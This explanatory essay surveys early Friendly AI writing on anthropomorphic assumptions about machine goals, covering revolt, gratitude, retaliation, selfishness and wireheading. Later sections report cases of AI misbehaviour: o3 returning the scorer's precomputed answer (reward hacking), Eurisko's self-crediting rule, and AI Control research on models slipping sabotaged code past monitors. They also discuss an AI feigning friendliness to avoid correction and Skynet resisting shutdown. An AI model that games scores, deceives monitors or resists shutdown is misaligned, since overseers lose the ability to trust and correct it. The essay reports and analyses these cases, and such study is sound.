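# Anthropomorphic expectations about machine goals in early Friendly AI writing, 2001 to 2008

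## What was written between 2001 and 2008, and the ideas it relies on

Between 2001 and 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argued that two common predictions about machines more intelligent than humans come from the same mistake. One is that such a machine would want to revolt because it would resent taking orders from slower creatures. The other is that it would be kind, either because it would become good as it became more intelligent or because it would feel grateful to the people who made it. The mistake is anthropomorphism, which means expecting human properties, here motives and emotions, in something that is not human. On this view, someone who predicts revolt or gratitude has worked out what a person would feel in the machine's position and then assumed that the machine would feel the same.

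The dispute began on mailing lists. In September 2000 the Extropians list, for enthusiasts of radical future technology, had a long thread titled "Why would AI want to be friendly?" One member, signing as Zero Powers, expected that in the machine's place he or she would look down on humans and feel exploited by requests to solve their "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky (2000), in *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, replied that this described how Powers would feel. He argued that evolution gives humans self-centred goals and a knack for spotting cheats because both were advantageous to their ancestors, which is no reason to expect either in a machine. Powers asked later that day whether a machine that had passed the human level would start to wonder if it was fair for ignorant humans to give it orders. Another member, xgl (2000), answered that self-interest is an evolved adaptation and fairness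 mostly a human concept.

Yudkowsky also rejected the hopeful answers. Michael Lorrey expected a machine to grasp quickly that it owed its existence to its creators. Yudkowsky (2000), answering Lorrey, granted that evolution had shaped the creators but denied that their creation would therefore share their behaviour. Jon Reeves asked what motive a machine could have for exterminating several billion people. Yudkowsky (2000) replied that it would have none; the worry was that it would see no particular difference between humans and other matter, and would use them for spare parts. He added that if the machine did wish to be friendly, it would be because the programmers had put that wish there.

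### The institute and its texts

Yudkowsky was twenty at the time and had recently founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. MIRI writes in its own history that it was founded to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realized sometime between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such AI with human values would be a problem. The shift may have been less sharp than this account suggests, since the mission on the institute's early tax filings was already to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI.

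Yudkowsky had also once believed in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. Yudkowsky (2004) admitted this mistake on SL4, a second mailing list for these subjects that had opened in February 2000, and wrote that an AI was likely to turn the solar system into paperclips unless people deliberately worked to prevent it. The reply to Powers four years earlier had been more optimistic, concluding that if all ultimate goals are arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people ask, for lack of anything better to do.

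The first of the three bodies of writing grew directly out of the list arguments. In September 2000 Yudkowsky took a break from a longer paper on AI design to write what was meant to be a short companion piece on friendliness. Eight months later the companion was twice the length of everything else in the paper. On 18 April 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced a version for comment and asked readers to check its list of frequent questions before sending objections, since the institute had already heard many of them. Version 1.0, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), came out on 15 June. It used "Friendly AI" to mean both AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, and the study of how to build such AI. Most of the document is about design, but in section 4, "Beyond Anthropomorphism", Yudkowsky argues against expecting AI to be human-like. He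 takes up supposed machine instincts such as retaliation, selfishness and political rebellion, and looks for a cause that could have put each of them into a machine.

The second text is a book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". A draft was circulating by 6 June 2006, when Yudkowsky (2006) defended it on SL4 against Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist whose proposal for machines that love humans he had attacked in the draft. The Korean translation on the institute's site carries the draft date 31 August 2006. The chapter appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an Oxford University Press volume that put AI alongside asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky wrote it for readers who had never seen the mailing lists, and it is more pessimistic than the 2001 document, which expressed hope of solving the problem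 with plenty of safety margin. In the chapter, he treats Friendly AI as probably solvable, but thinks it even more likely that nobody will get round to solving it in time.

The last group is the essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky (2008) posted the four most relevant to machine goals within about a week: "The Psychological Unity of Humankind" on 24 June, "The Design Space of Minds-In-General", about how many kinds of mind are possible, on 25 June, "No Universally Compelling Arguments" on 26 June, and "Created Already In Motion" on 1 July. In February 2009 the posts became the initial material for LessWrong, the community site where much of the later discussion of AI risk took place.

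### Final and instrumental goals

By 24 September 2000, the Extropians thread had been running for weeks. In a later message, Yudkowsky (2000) complained, "Nobody is even bothering to distinguish between subgoals and supergoals." Subgoals and supergoals were the 2001 terms for what philosophers and AI researchers now call instrumental and final goals, respectively. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it serves another goal.

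*Creating Friendly AI* illustrates the difference with a commuter. She opens the car door to get into the car, gets into the car to drive to work, and drives to work to do her job. If she loses her keys, she takes the train, and the car door stops mattering to her because opening it was valuable only as a means to her other goals.

The document gives a numerical example of how an instrumental goal borrows its value from the goal it serves. Suppose a system rates the outcome of doing A at 23.75 and the outcome of not doing A at 8.94. The value of doing A is the difference, 14.81. If some event E has an 83 percent chance of bringing A about, E becomes an instrumental goal with a value of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the system then learns something that cuts the advantage of A to 10.06, the value of E drops at once to 8.35, without any reprogramming. Instrumental goals are a way of saving effort.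 Given unlimited computing power, Yudkowsky added, a system could do without them and score every possible action directly by how well it serves the final goal.

Much of the later argument depends on this distinction between final and instrumental goals. In a system that keeps them separate, a useful action remains a means, and the system abandons it wherever it would damage the final goal. People on the mailing lists may have been right that retaliation, for example, is sometimes useful, but it doesn't follow that an intelligent machine would come to value it for its own sake. The argument's weakness is that it assumes a clean separation, which an engineer might achieve but which is not a feature of minds in general. Yudkowsky conceded that humans are not built so neatly, since a person's final goals could be the philosophy they profess, their emotions, or pleasure and pain, depending on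 how one looks at them.

### Predicting the destination without the route

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter uses the idea of an optimization process, rather than introspection, as a guide to what a machine will do. It defines an optimization process as a system that hits small targets in large search spaces and so produces coherent effects in the real world. In plainer terms, an optimization process is anything that reliably steers outcomes into a small part of what is possible.

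In the example, a visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor cannot predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but can confidently predict that they will end up at the airport. If the friend lived across town, every turn would be different, but the prediction would be the same. Similarly, a weaker chess player cannot foresee a stronger opponent's moves, since anyone who could would play at least as well, but can foresee losing.

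The definition deliberately leaves out thoughts and feelings. A human planner is an optimization process, and so is natural selection, which produces wings and eyes without wanting anything. Before the late 1960s, many biologists made the error that Yudkowsky was warning about. They predicted the results of evolution by imagining what they would do in its place, and wrongly expected it to do "all sorts of nice things". So there was at least one precedent for human intuition being a poor guide to a powerful process that produced intricate, purposeful-looking results.

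The concept does not specify the target. The passenger can predict that the car will reach the airport because she knows that her friend means to take her there. Without that knowledge, she could predict from her friend's driving skill only that the car would arrive somewhere the friend had chosen. Yudkowsky also acknowledges in the chapter that splitting a mind into "capability" and "motive", as the airport example does, is itself a human way of looking at things, which he kept because it is useful.

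### Why complex traits are universal in a species

The remaining idea, the complex functional adaptation, comes from evolutionary biology, and section 4 of the 2001 document relies mostly on it. Such an adaptation is an evolved trait with many interdependent parts. Eyes and wings are examples, and Yudkowsky argued that human instincts such as the urge to hit back are too.

The chapter shows with a short calculation why such traits cannot be rare. Imagine a trait that needs ten genes and fails if any one of them is missing. Let half the population carry each gene, independently of the others. The chance that a given organism has all ten is

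(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

One organism in 1,024 has the working trait. The rest carry only pieces of it, which may be no use to them. Selection has little effect on a trait this rare, and sexual reproduction weakens that effect further, because an organism with the trait passes on only a shuffled half of its genes, so most of its offspring will lack the full set. Even when each gene is in 90 percent of the population, only about 35 percent of organisms have the trait. At 99 percent, nearly one in ten still lacks it.

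Traits with many interlocking parts evolve one gene at a time, as Yudkowsky explained in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Gene A has to be useful by itself, and it spreads until almost every member of the species has it. A gene B that depends on A gives a reliable advantage only after that, and then B spreads too. A third gene can now build on both. By the time the trait has ten interlocking parts, practically the whole species has all ten.

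Yudkowsky took the argument from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. In *On Universality and Uniqueness*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) asked how there can be one human nature when every human is genetically unique. They answered that recombination would break up complex machinery if its genes varied much from person to person, so selection keeps that machinery nearly uniform and most variation is in minor traits. The argument applies only to intricate traits whose parts depend on each other, so people can still differ in height or in how hot-tempered they are.

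The argument has two consequences for machine goals. The first is an explanation of why people anthropomorphize so easily. If all humans run on nearly the same machinery, the quickest way for one of them to predict another is to imagine being that person. This worked for our ancestors because every powerful intelligence they met was human. As evidence that the habit persists even when people know better, the chapter cites an experiment that the psychologists Barrett and Keil published in 1996. Their subjects said they believed that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described someone in one place doing one thing after another. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same mistake, though significantly less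 often. This is decent evidence that people picture a machine as a sort of person even when that contradicts their stated beliefs about it. The experiment covered only location and attention. People plausibly make the same mistake about motives, but Barrett and Keil did not test that.

The other consequence is that there is no reason to expect human instincts to arise on their own in a program's code. Those instincts have many parts, which natural selection took a very long time to assemble, and a program has no such history. Yudkowsky compared the idea that they would to pizzas growing on palm trees.

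### The kind of AI these texts assumed

The argument rules out only instincts that appear in a machine for no reason, so it depends on how people build the machine. Not everyone on the lists expected them to write it line by line. Eugene Leitl (2000) could see only two routes to robust AI: reproducing the development of the brain in a computer, or breeding programs by artificial evolution. A copied brain would keep its instincts. A bred population would go through its own selection process, and *Creating Friendly AI* acknowledged that evolving societies of AIs would make friendliness substantially more difficult.

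In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) was thinking of a designed mind. He described general intelligence as a large system of interdependent specialized processes on five levels, from code at the bottom to deliberation at the top. He dismissed the old hope that a layered neural network trained by backpropagation (a method of correcting a network's internal settings from its errors) would turn out intelligent, comparing it to the hopes of the alchemists. But he saw a danger that researchers would accumulate algorithms that worked without understanding why, and would trust the result to be friendly.

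Current language models are layered neural networks that developers train by backpropagation. In pre-training, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by humans. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts, until it behaves as an assistant.

Nobody in these discussions in 2001 expected AI to come about this way. Yudkowsky did imagine a young AI reading Usenet archives, newspapers and novels in bulk to learn about humans, but its goals were to come from its programmers.

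## The rebellious machine of films and stories

When Yudkowsky wrote about machine goals in 2001, his readers already knew the hostile machine from plays and films. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, Czech for forced labour, in *R.U.R.* (1920), a play in which artificial workers turn on their makers. An island factory makes flesh-and-blood robots and sells them around the world as cheap workers. Their designer left out everything a worker does not need, including feelings, yet some begin to refuse orders. One robot, Radius, says he wants no master and wants to be master over people. The robots issue a manifesto calling humanity a parasite and kill everyone except a builder named Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

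In *Terminator 2* (1991) the enemy is Skynet, a military computer in charge of America's strategic defence. It learns quickly and becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, so it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the counterattack will kill its enemies at home. In *The Matrix* (1999) machines have won a war against humanity. They use human bodies for power and keep human minds in a simulated world, where programs called agents act as police. One of them, Agent Smith, tells a prisoner that humans are a disease, that he cannot stand the smell of the place and that he wants to get out.

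These stories are persuasive because they are right about people. Exploited people often endure their situation until resistance looks possible, then revolt. Enslaved people in French Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791, and by 1804 they had defeated a French army and founded Haiti. A machine more capable than its owners would be doing unpaid work for them and would have the power to refuse. Every intelligent worker anyone has met would resent that arrangement, but all of those workers were human, which makes the argument weaker when applied to machines.

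The objection that human feelings do not appear in machines by themselves does not apply to Čapek's *R.U.R.*, because one of their makers caused the robots' resentment. Late in the play, Dr Gall, the factory's head of physiology, confesses that he secretly changed how he made some of the robots because the manager's wife had begged him to give them souls.

### Where the picture came from

Yudkowsky argued that people write such stories, whether or not they are true, because drama needs a problem and the most obvious one is a conflict between two human wills. Writers therefore worry that AIs will be enemies who revolt, allies who betray us, or comrades whose affection does not last. People have the same worries about each other, and Yudkowsky traced them to social instincts that evolved for dealing with other people. The Singularity Institute's short popular introduction, *What is Friendly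 AI?* (2001), added that fiction writers like to show obedience imposed on a machine against its nature, because the breakdown of that control gives them a ready-made plot.

This explanation shows that the popularity of the rebellious machine story is poor evidence that machines would rebel, since people would tell the story whether or not it was true. It doesn't show that the story is wrong. The fear of snakes probably has an evolutionary origin too, and some snakes are venomous. To conclude that a machine would not rebel, Yudkowsky also needed his separate argument that complex human instincts do not arise in code by chance.

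In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky used Agent Smith from The Matrix to show how easily people give machines human emotions without noticing. Smith is supposedly an artificial intelligence, and at first he is cool and expressionless. Later, while interrogating the prisoner Morpheus, he vents his disgust with humanity, and his face shows the expression that people in every known culture use for disgust. That expression is part of human biology, and the film gives no reason why a program should have it. The example is limited because a human actor had to play Smith and film-makers are not making forecasts. The mailing-list members who expected a real AI to feel exploited are better evidence that people make this mistake in earnest.

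The chapter also cites the covers of old science fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky doubted that the artist had reasoned that giant insects must find women attractive. Instead, the artist treated the woman's attractiveness as a fact about her that any creature would notice, without considering how the alien's mind worked. Someone who assumes that servitude is hateful can make the same mistake about a machine without ever forming an opinion about machine psychology.

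Skynet fits this diagnosis less well, and Yudkowsky was inconsistent about it. Early in *Creating Friendly AI* he gave it as an example of an "Evil Hollywood AI", but in the notes on films at the end he wrote that the enemy machines of the *Terminator* films don't have enough personality to count. The notes are more accurate. Skynet never speaks in *Terminator 2*, and its only motive in the film is to stop people from switching it off, a goal a machine might have without being able to hate anyone.

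### The list of movie clichés

*Creating Friendly AI* also contains a half-joking list of clichés about AIs in films, many of them about emotion. Film AIs know nothing about obvious emotions, the kind that show in the body as tears or laughter. They ask about tears and don't understand the answer, as when the reprogrammed Terminator in *Terminator 2* asks a boy why people cry. Yet they never need to ask about subtler feelings, such as the wish to win someone over to one's own opinion, and they show those feelings themselves. Evil film AIs make speeches to justify themselves, which Yudkowsky guaranteed no real AI would do.

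The AIs in films behave like emotionally repressed people. When they begin to have feelings, they refuse to admit it. An evil AI that turns good gradually acquires the full set of human emotions, while a good AI that turns evil acquires all the negative emotions at once. An AI that is unmoved by thousands of deaths feels remorse when it kills its creator.

The other clichés are about abilities. Film AIs understand ordinary spoken English however primitive they are, even when they disastrously misinterpret their missions. They give the results of calculations to more decimal places than anyone needs. They think at human speed except on stereotypically intellectual tasks, which they finish instantly. Yudkowsky added two conventions that he considered fairly realistic: a newly created AI can take over the world's computer networks in five minutes, and a spaceship's computer can beat any of the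 crew at chess.

Several of these are now easy to check. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five standard tests of how well a person understands and handles emotions (*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*). The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. The film AIs lacked knowledge about feelings, which is what these written tests measure. The tests cannot show whether a model has feelings.

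| Convention on the 2001 list | Language models of 2025 and 2026 | Were the films right? |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI understands ordinary language, however primitive it is | They understand it well, even those that often fail at long practical tasks. Chess programs and many other AIs have no language at all | Mostly |
| An AI can misread its mission without misreading English | They parse a request correctly and still sometimes do what the user did not want | Yes |
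| AIs do not understand tears or laughter | They explain both readily, and did better than people in the tests by Schlegel and colleagues | No |
| AIs argue for their opinions without having to ask what persuasion is | They write persuasively without any explanation of it | Yes |
| AIs behave like repressed people | Most are warm and chatty, though many deny having feelings or express doubt when someone asks | Mostly not |
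| AIs give too many decimal places | They usually round to suit the question | No |
| AIs do intellectual tasks instantly and everything else at human speed | They write faster than people on any subject and take longer over harder problems | No |
| A ship's computer wins at chess (realistic, in Yudkowsky's view) | Chess programs beat everyone. Language models without such a program played much worse in 2025 | Yes, for chess programs |
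| A new AI takes over all networks in five minutes (realistic, in Yudkowsky's view) | They can find and exploit security flaws, but none has taken over the global network | Not so far |

The complaint about language proved the least accurate. It assumed that a primitive AI would lack language, but fluent conversation came early, because developers trained their models on text, and reliable independent work came later. Scriptwriters got this right by accident, since they needed characters who could talk.

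Yudkowsky was correct that it was unrealistic for film AIs not to understand tears. But his own picture of a young AI was similar, since he expected it to need long conversations with its programmers before it understood why someone had punched it. Neither he nor the scriptwriters foresaw a machine that could explain both tears and punches from its first day in use. The clichés about AIs turning good or evil are harder to judge from everyday use because they concern motives.

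### Two ways for a wish to go wrong

The story of a machine that misreads its mission follows a much older kind of story, in which a djinn, a fairy or the Devil grants a wish in the wrong way. Yudkowsky called this the Devil's Contract problem. He pictured the possible meanings of a wish as a region, with interpretations that satisfy both the words and their purpose in the middle, and interpretations that satisfy only the words at the edges. The person who made the wish is unpleasantly surprised when the servant picks an interpretation from the edge.

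In what Yudkowsky called the diabolic form, the servant has desires of its own and resents taking orders. It has to obey the letter of the wish, so it looks for the reading that suits it best. Someone who asks for renewed youth becomes a baby, and someone who asks for a long life becomes a Galapagos tortoise. In the golemic form, the servant has no such desires and fails to see what the person meant, so its choice of reading is more or less random. Yudkowsky took his examples of this form from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*, in which a golem digs a ditch ten miles long or polishes dishes until they are as thin as paper.

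Yudkowsky thought that most stories about AI were "diabolic fairy tales", and that they had taught people to worry about resentment, which nobody had any reason to build into a machine. A golemic failure, in which a machine lacks the context behind its goal, requires no resentment. Suppose an AI runs a city's traffic and treats congestion as bad in itself, with no idea why people care about it. It might start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, because it has no idea that running people over is bad, rather than because it values traffic above human life. He called this lack of context "extremely dangerous", even in a machine that could never be more than a traffic controller.

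Even so, Yudkowsky thought people raised the whole problem, including its golemic form, far too often. When people decide to cross a street, they don't wonder whether "crossing" might mean paving it over, so a mind can evidently interpret its own wishes sensibly. Sceptics liked to imagine an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the entire solar system into computers to do it. He replied that this alarms an audience only because everyone knows it isn't what the person wanted. If people have that knowledge, designers might be able to give it to an AI.

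He sketched how this could work in a series of short dialogues. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In the first dialogue it ignores his protests, because changing its goal would make the copies less likely. In the last, it treats his words as evidence about what its goal should be, and knows it has misread such evidence before. It asks him before acting, because asking takes ten seconds and a mistake could destroy the Midwest.

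Language models bear out part of this. They usually grasp what a person means, so the purely golemic mistake has become less common. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described a different failure in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a piece of software run faster, but the model found the answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returned that instead. When researchers asked about such behaviour, the model's replies showed that it could tell users did not want this. A likely cause is training that rewarded high scores however the model got them. Neither resentment nor incomprehension explains the case. Yudkowsky allowed for something similar in half a sentence, where he credited "some of the better speculations" with imagining an AI that has an unforeseen tendency unlike any human one. That idea now looks more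 important than either of the forms he named.

### The adversarial attitude

Yudkowsky used "adversarial attitude" for the habit of treating an AI like a person one suspects of planning a betrayal. Someone with this attitude keeps adding safeguards and sees every gain in the machine's understanding as a threat. He believed that films spread this attitude, and he predicted that because of it, Congress would demand something like unbreakable "Asimov Laws" if it ever regulated AI. The name refers to the rules forbidding robots to harm people in Isaac Asimov's stories.

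His main objection was that there is no hostile will to hold back unless somebody creates one. *What is Friendly AI?* compares the effort to charging at a locked door and finding it ajar. He also thought such safeguards would fail against an AI that really was hostile, and his slogan was "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He reasoned that the AI might become far more intelligent than its guards, and that any restraint relying on its being stupid or misinformed would eventually fail.

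Rules that clash with an AI's goals also pose an engineering problem, because an AI that can rewrite its own code would treat them as errors to correct. The programmers would have to add more rules to protect the first ones, and still more each time the AI found a new line of thought, until they preferred a stupid machine to a capable one. Yudkowsky called this the "Adversarial Swamp".

He still wanted precautions against accidents. People know without thinking that dropping a refrigerator from a third-storey window calls for more care than opening a bottle of Coke. An AI might not, so he proposed that it first test whether an action could have large, irreversible effects, and then examine the consequences of any action that could. He also wanted the AI to consult its programmers if it began to improve faster than they could guide it, and never to hide its actions or thoughts from them.

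The most elaborate precaution was a "flight recorder" that would store every input to the AI, with exact timing, in a form nobody could alter, so that programmers could reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. It was meant to catch an AI whose goals had gone wrong and which was pretending to be friendly to avoid correction. Such an AI would have to hide the moment it decided to pretend from every analysis tool that people might later invent. But a full check of a three-year project could take another three years, and Yudkowsky didn't expect the institute to have the money for the recorder at the start. In the cheaper version, the AI would write its thoughts in readable form to a log it couldn't change, so that the log would show any intention to hide something before the hiding began.

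Yudkowsky thought these safeguards differed from guarding against an enemy because the AI would agree to them. If programmers asked a young Friendly AI about another new, untested AI, it would recommend safeguards. It should recommend the same ones for itself, because it would have no human bias in its own favour and even a stray burst of radiation could flip a bit in its memory and change its goals.

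This reasoning assumes that the AI is already friendly. If the programmers had got its goals wrong from the beginning, they could learn nothing from its consent, because a clever AI with bad goals would consent too. Developers now monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer. This is close to Yudkowsky's flight recorder and has the limitation he pointed out, that it works only if the log captures the intention. Other researchers have returned to the stance he rejected. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) assumed that a capable model was trying to slip sabotaged code past its overseers, and tested whether a weaker, trusted model could help catch it. They needed to suppose only that nobody could yet verify the model's goals, not that it resented anyone.

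## The argued case that a machine would retaliate or put itself first, and the reply of 2001

Films were only one source of the expectation that intelligent machines would cause trouble. Hugo de Garis, who led a group in Brussels designing an artificial brain with nearly 100 million artificial neurons, warned in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001) that such machines might one day decide to exterminate humans because we were so inferior and such a pest. He wrote that the long-term prospect kept him awake at night, but he didn't explain why machines would decide this, writing only "for whatever reason".

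A machine might harm people because it looks down on them, or simply because they are in its way. Yudkowsky's reply in *Creating Friendly AI*, published less than four months after this argument, deals mostly with human feelings such as contempt for inferiors. It does much less to rule out a machine that harms people without contempt, as a farmer can poison rats without despising them.

### A punch in the nose

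Yudkowsky began with retaliation because people can easily see that it is a human reflex. Someone who takes a punch in the nose will usually punch back, and holding back takes self-control. To work out what an AI would do, he broke the punch into a chain of causes:

1. The attacker has a motive, which the AI does not know.
2. To serve that motive, she wants to damage the AI.
3. To damage it, she decides to punch it.
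4. She aims her fist at the place where the AI is.
5. The fist travels towards that place, and the AI's nose stays there.
6. The fist hits the nose.
7. The AI suffers damage.

To prevent a second punch, the AI has to break the chain of events that leads to it. An AI that knew nothing about people would resolve to stand somewhere else next time, because it understands and can control the position of its nose. That would fail, because the attacker aims at the nose wherever it goes. An AI that knew a little more might suppose that the human had a good reason, and ask whether it should be punching itself in the nose every so often. Once a programmer had explained that there was no good reason, the AI might politely ask the attacker to stop wanting to punch it.

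Retaliation is much harder for an AI to think of. By itself it only harms a human, which the AI has no reason to want. The AI would first have to work out that the attacker meant to hurt it in particular, and Yudkowsky thought this was less obvious than it sounds. Suppose an AI managing a city's traffic needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to do its job well, and someone who hates the AI removes one gigabyte. The AI can tell that it will now predict traffic less well, but not whether the attacker was aiming at the memory, the city's traffic or the AI as a whole. People rarely have this trouble because from birth they see the world as made up of persons, including themselves.

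The AI would also need the idea of an enemy, someone who gains whenever it loses. It might get this from playing chess. Then it would have to learn that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Tit for Tat, a simple policy of this kind from game theory, is to cooperate at first and then copy the other player's last move. It works only on players who think about how others will respond. Even an AI that had learned all this might not know about double standards, and if it punched back, a crowd of onlookers could call for its destruction. In a footnote, Yudkowsky suggested that once the crowd had seen that the AI was too friendly to retaliate, one of the programmers should punch the attacker.

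The scene shows how many assumptions are built into a human reflex. It is not a forecast, because, as he conceded, a real AI would already have come across thousands of hints that people punch back.

### Why retaliation would not become an instinct

Yudkowsky had been through one argument so often that he printed it as a script, with a blank for the behaviour in dispute. When the behaviour is retaliation, the other person begins by saying that hitting back is useful. Yudkowsky agrees that it sometimes is. The other person replies that the AI will therefore turn it into an instinct, because instincts are faster.

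For humans, an instinct to hit back is probably better than reasoning. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, so a person who had to reason out every punch would be too slow. Evolution also could not have produced the reasoning first, because animals were hitting back long before any of them could reason, and Yudkowsky knew of no case in which genes stored abstract knowledge. The computer he imagined takes two billion steps a second. Skipping the reasoning would make its response 0.01 percent faster, or perhaps 1 percent, because most of the computation goes into controlling the arm.

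An instinct to retaliate would save the AI almost no time when its reasoning already favoured retaliation. Because an instinct operates regardless of the consequences, it would also sometimes make the AI retaliate when doing so did more harm than good. The AI's present goals favour following its reasoning whenever the two conflict. The AI would therefore keep retaliation as an instrumental goal and work out whether to retaliate each time the question arose.

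This argument is sound for a machine that redesigns itself and can foresee the results, but it depends on the machine making the choice. If developers instead train a machine by strengthening whatever earned it a good score, a behaviour that usually scores well can become a fixed habit without anyone weighing its drawbacks.

### Selfishness as something added

Yudkowsky used retaliation as a practice case for a more important claim, arguing that selfishness is an evolved trait too. By selfishness he meant any observer-centred goals, which give a special place to whoever holds them, rather than greed alone. Human goals have much the same form from person to person, but "I" refers to someone different in each case. Even generosity is usually observer-centred, since people favour their own children and friends. He explained this by natural selection, which acts mainly on individuals and so builds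 goals around the individual.

A mind would not put itself at the centre of its goals unless someone built it that way. If someone pointed at a young AI and said "Look at that!", it would turn round to see what was behind it. If someone asked about its own welfare, it would not know what they meant. An older AI would understand the question but still see no reason to care. It would look after its own parts where they were useful, much as Yudkowsky needed his computer for many of his plans but did not value it for its own sake.

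Yudkowsky answered the objection that any mind able to think about itself will start to value itself. If self-reference had this effect, he argued, a goal system would come to value the goal system. Humans instead value the whole person, body included, and the whole person is what reproduces. This is good evidence that selection, rather than self-awareness, made humans selfish, but it doesn't rule out other causes of selfishness in a machine.

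Yudkowsky called the absence of observer-centred goals "the foundation stone upon which Friendly AI is built". If selfishness has to be added to a mind, the builders of a Friendly AI can leave it out, but if every mind were selfish by default, they would be back in the Adversarial Swamp, trying to suppress it. An AI built without selfishness would never have had interests of its own to give up, unlike a saint who has renounced hers. Yudkowsky found this one of the hardest points to get across, and he blamed the many personal philosophies that centre on the struggle between selfishness and altruism.

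The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had already suggested in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than "one based on fang and talon". Yudkowsky based a design on this possibility, which Vinge had mentioned in passing.

Yudkowsky also thought that the usual rule against letting anyone gather too much power might not apply to an AI. People learned that rule because humans have an evolved tendency to abuse power, and an AI might lack that tendency. He described a possible future in which a Friendly AI acts as an operating system for all the matter in human space. The AI would prevent anyone from killing, hurting or altering someone else without permission, and people would otherwise be free to do as they liked. He treated this "Sysop Scenario" as a side issue, but it makes a mistake about machine motives much more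 dangerous, because an AI without ambition could still have a badly chosen goal, and nobody could stop it in that position.

### Pleasure and pain

According to one common objection, any superintelligence would maximize its own pleasure and minimize its own pain, because nothing else is rational. Much of what people do does seem to come down to seeking pleasure or avoiding pain, and anything that learns needs some signal of whether it has done well or badly. Perhaps, then, every mind that learns must have something like pleasure and must want more of it.

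Yudkowsky replied by separating the functions of pain. Pain makes people less likely to repeat whatever led to it, alerts them to damage, and pulls their attention away from everything else. An AI could perform the useful functions by reasoning. Suppose it gets distracted while crossing a room and slips on a banana peel. It can give more weight to the part of its mind that suggested looking at the floor and less to the part that was distracted. If it has broken a toe, it can keep weight off the toe, because a worse break would stop it from crossing other rooms. Each step serves the goal it already had, and none requires pain. The AI could also do things that pain and pleasure cannot, such as improving a part of its mind that nearly solved a problem but failed. Animals got an automatic system because they needed to learn from their mistakes long before they could think about them.

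According to a subtler version of the objection, which doesn't mention feelings, whatever a system uses to track its success will become its real goal. An AI that counts the goals it has achieved would, on this view, end up pursuing only a higher count, and would fill whole solar systems with memory to store a larger number. This is usually called wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire.

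Yudkowsky pointed out that a mind with this weakness would have no reason to stop at the counter. It could settle for believing that the counter was high, then for some sign that it believed this, and so on without end. He also argued that an AI compares possible futures by the goals it has now. If it wants people to be safe and pictures a future in which its counter is huge and nobody is safe, it will see that future as a breakdown to avoid.

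Yudkowsky knew of a real program that had done something similar. In the early 1980s the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, which invented its own rules of thumb and rated their worth. One rule quickly rose almost to the highest possible rating, 999. Lenat's team found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The team had to move some of the code out of the program's reach, but Yudkowsky thought that a more intelligent system would recognize a change like the rule's as bad and reject it.

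It would do so only if it already cared about discoveries more than ratings. No part of Eurisko had a high rating as its goal; the rule did well because the rating system happened to credit it. The reply therefore shows that a mind need not confuse success with the signs of success, but it does not show that a system people have shaped by scoring will avoid that confusion. In METR's recent o3 case, the model received a score for a job it had not done by returning the scoring program's own answer.

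### Selfish machines in a market

Some people concluded that a community of self-interested AIs would outcompete a community of Friendly ones, because market economies run largely on self-interest and have done far better than command economies. They reasoned that in a market, resources flow to whoever uses them best, without anyone having to decide who that is. Selfless AIs that shared everything equally would waste resources on the less able among them, and would lose. Something like this outlook was common on the Extropians list. In September 2000, James Rogers expected "fierce competition among intelligent, self-directed entities" to continue, mostly outside the physical world.

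Yudkowsky objected that AIs with a shared goal need not share resources equally. They can give more to the ablest if that best serves the goal. They can trade and compete with each other, and act as if they were selfish wherever that gives better results. They can also cooperate in ways that selfish AIs cannot, because selfish AIs will accept only arrangements that benefit each of them. On this view, self-interest is a limitation that human economies have to work around. Command economies failed partly because they relied on values that people did not have.

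He also questioned why there should be a community of AIs at all. Humans work in groups because nobody can make a bigger human. But no one replaces a human worker with ten chimpanzees, and an AI with ten times as many computers might do better as one large mind than as ten small ones.

This reply is strong on efficiency, because AIs with a common goal can copy any method that works for selfish ones, provided they can tell that it works. But competition can still favour dangerous machines. Vinge had argued in 1993 that any rules strict enough to keep a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable than a machine without them, so competition between humans would favour the more dangerous kind. His argument requires selfishness only in the people who build or buy the machines.

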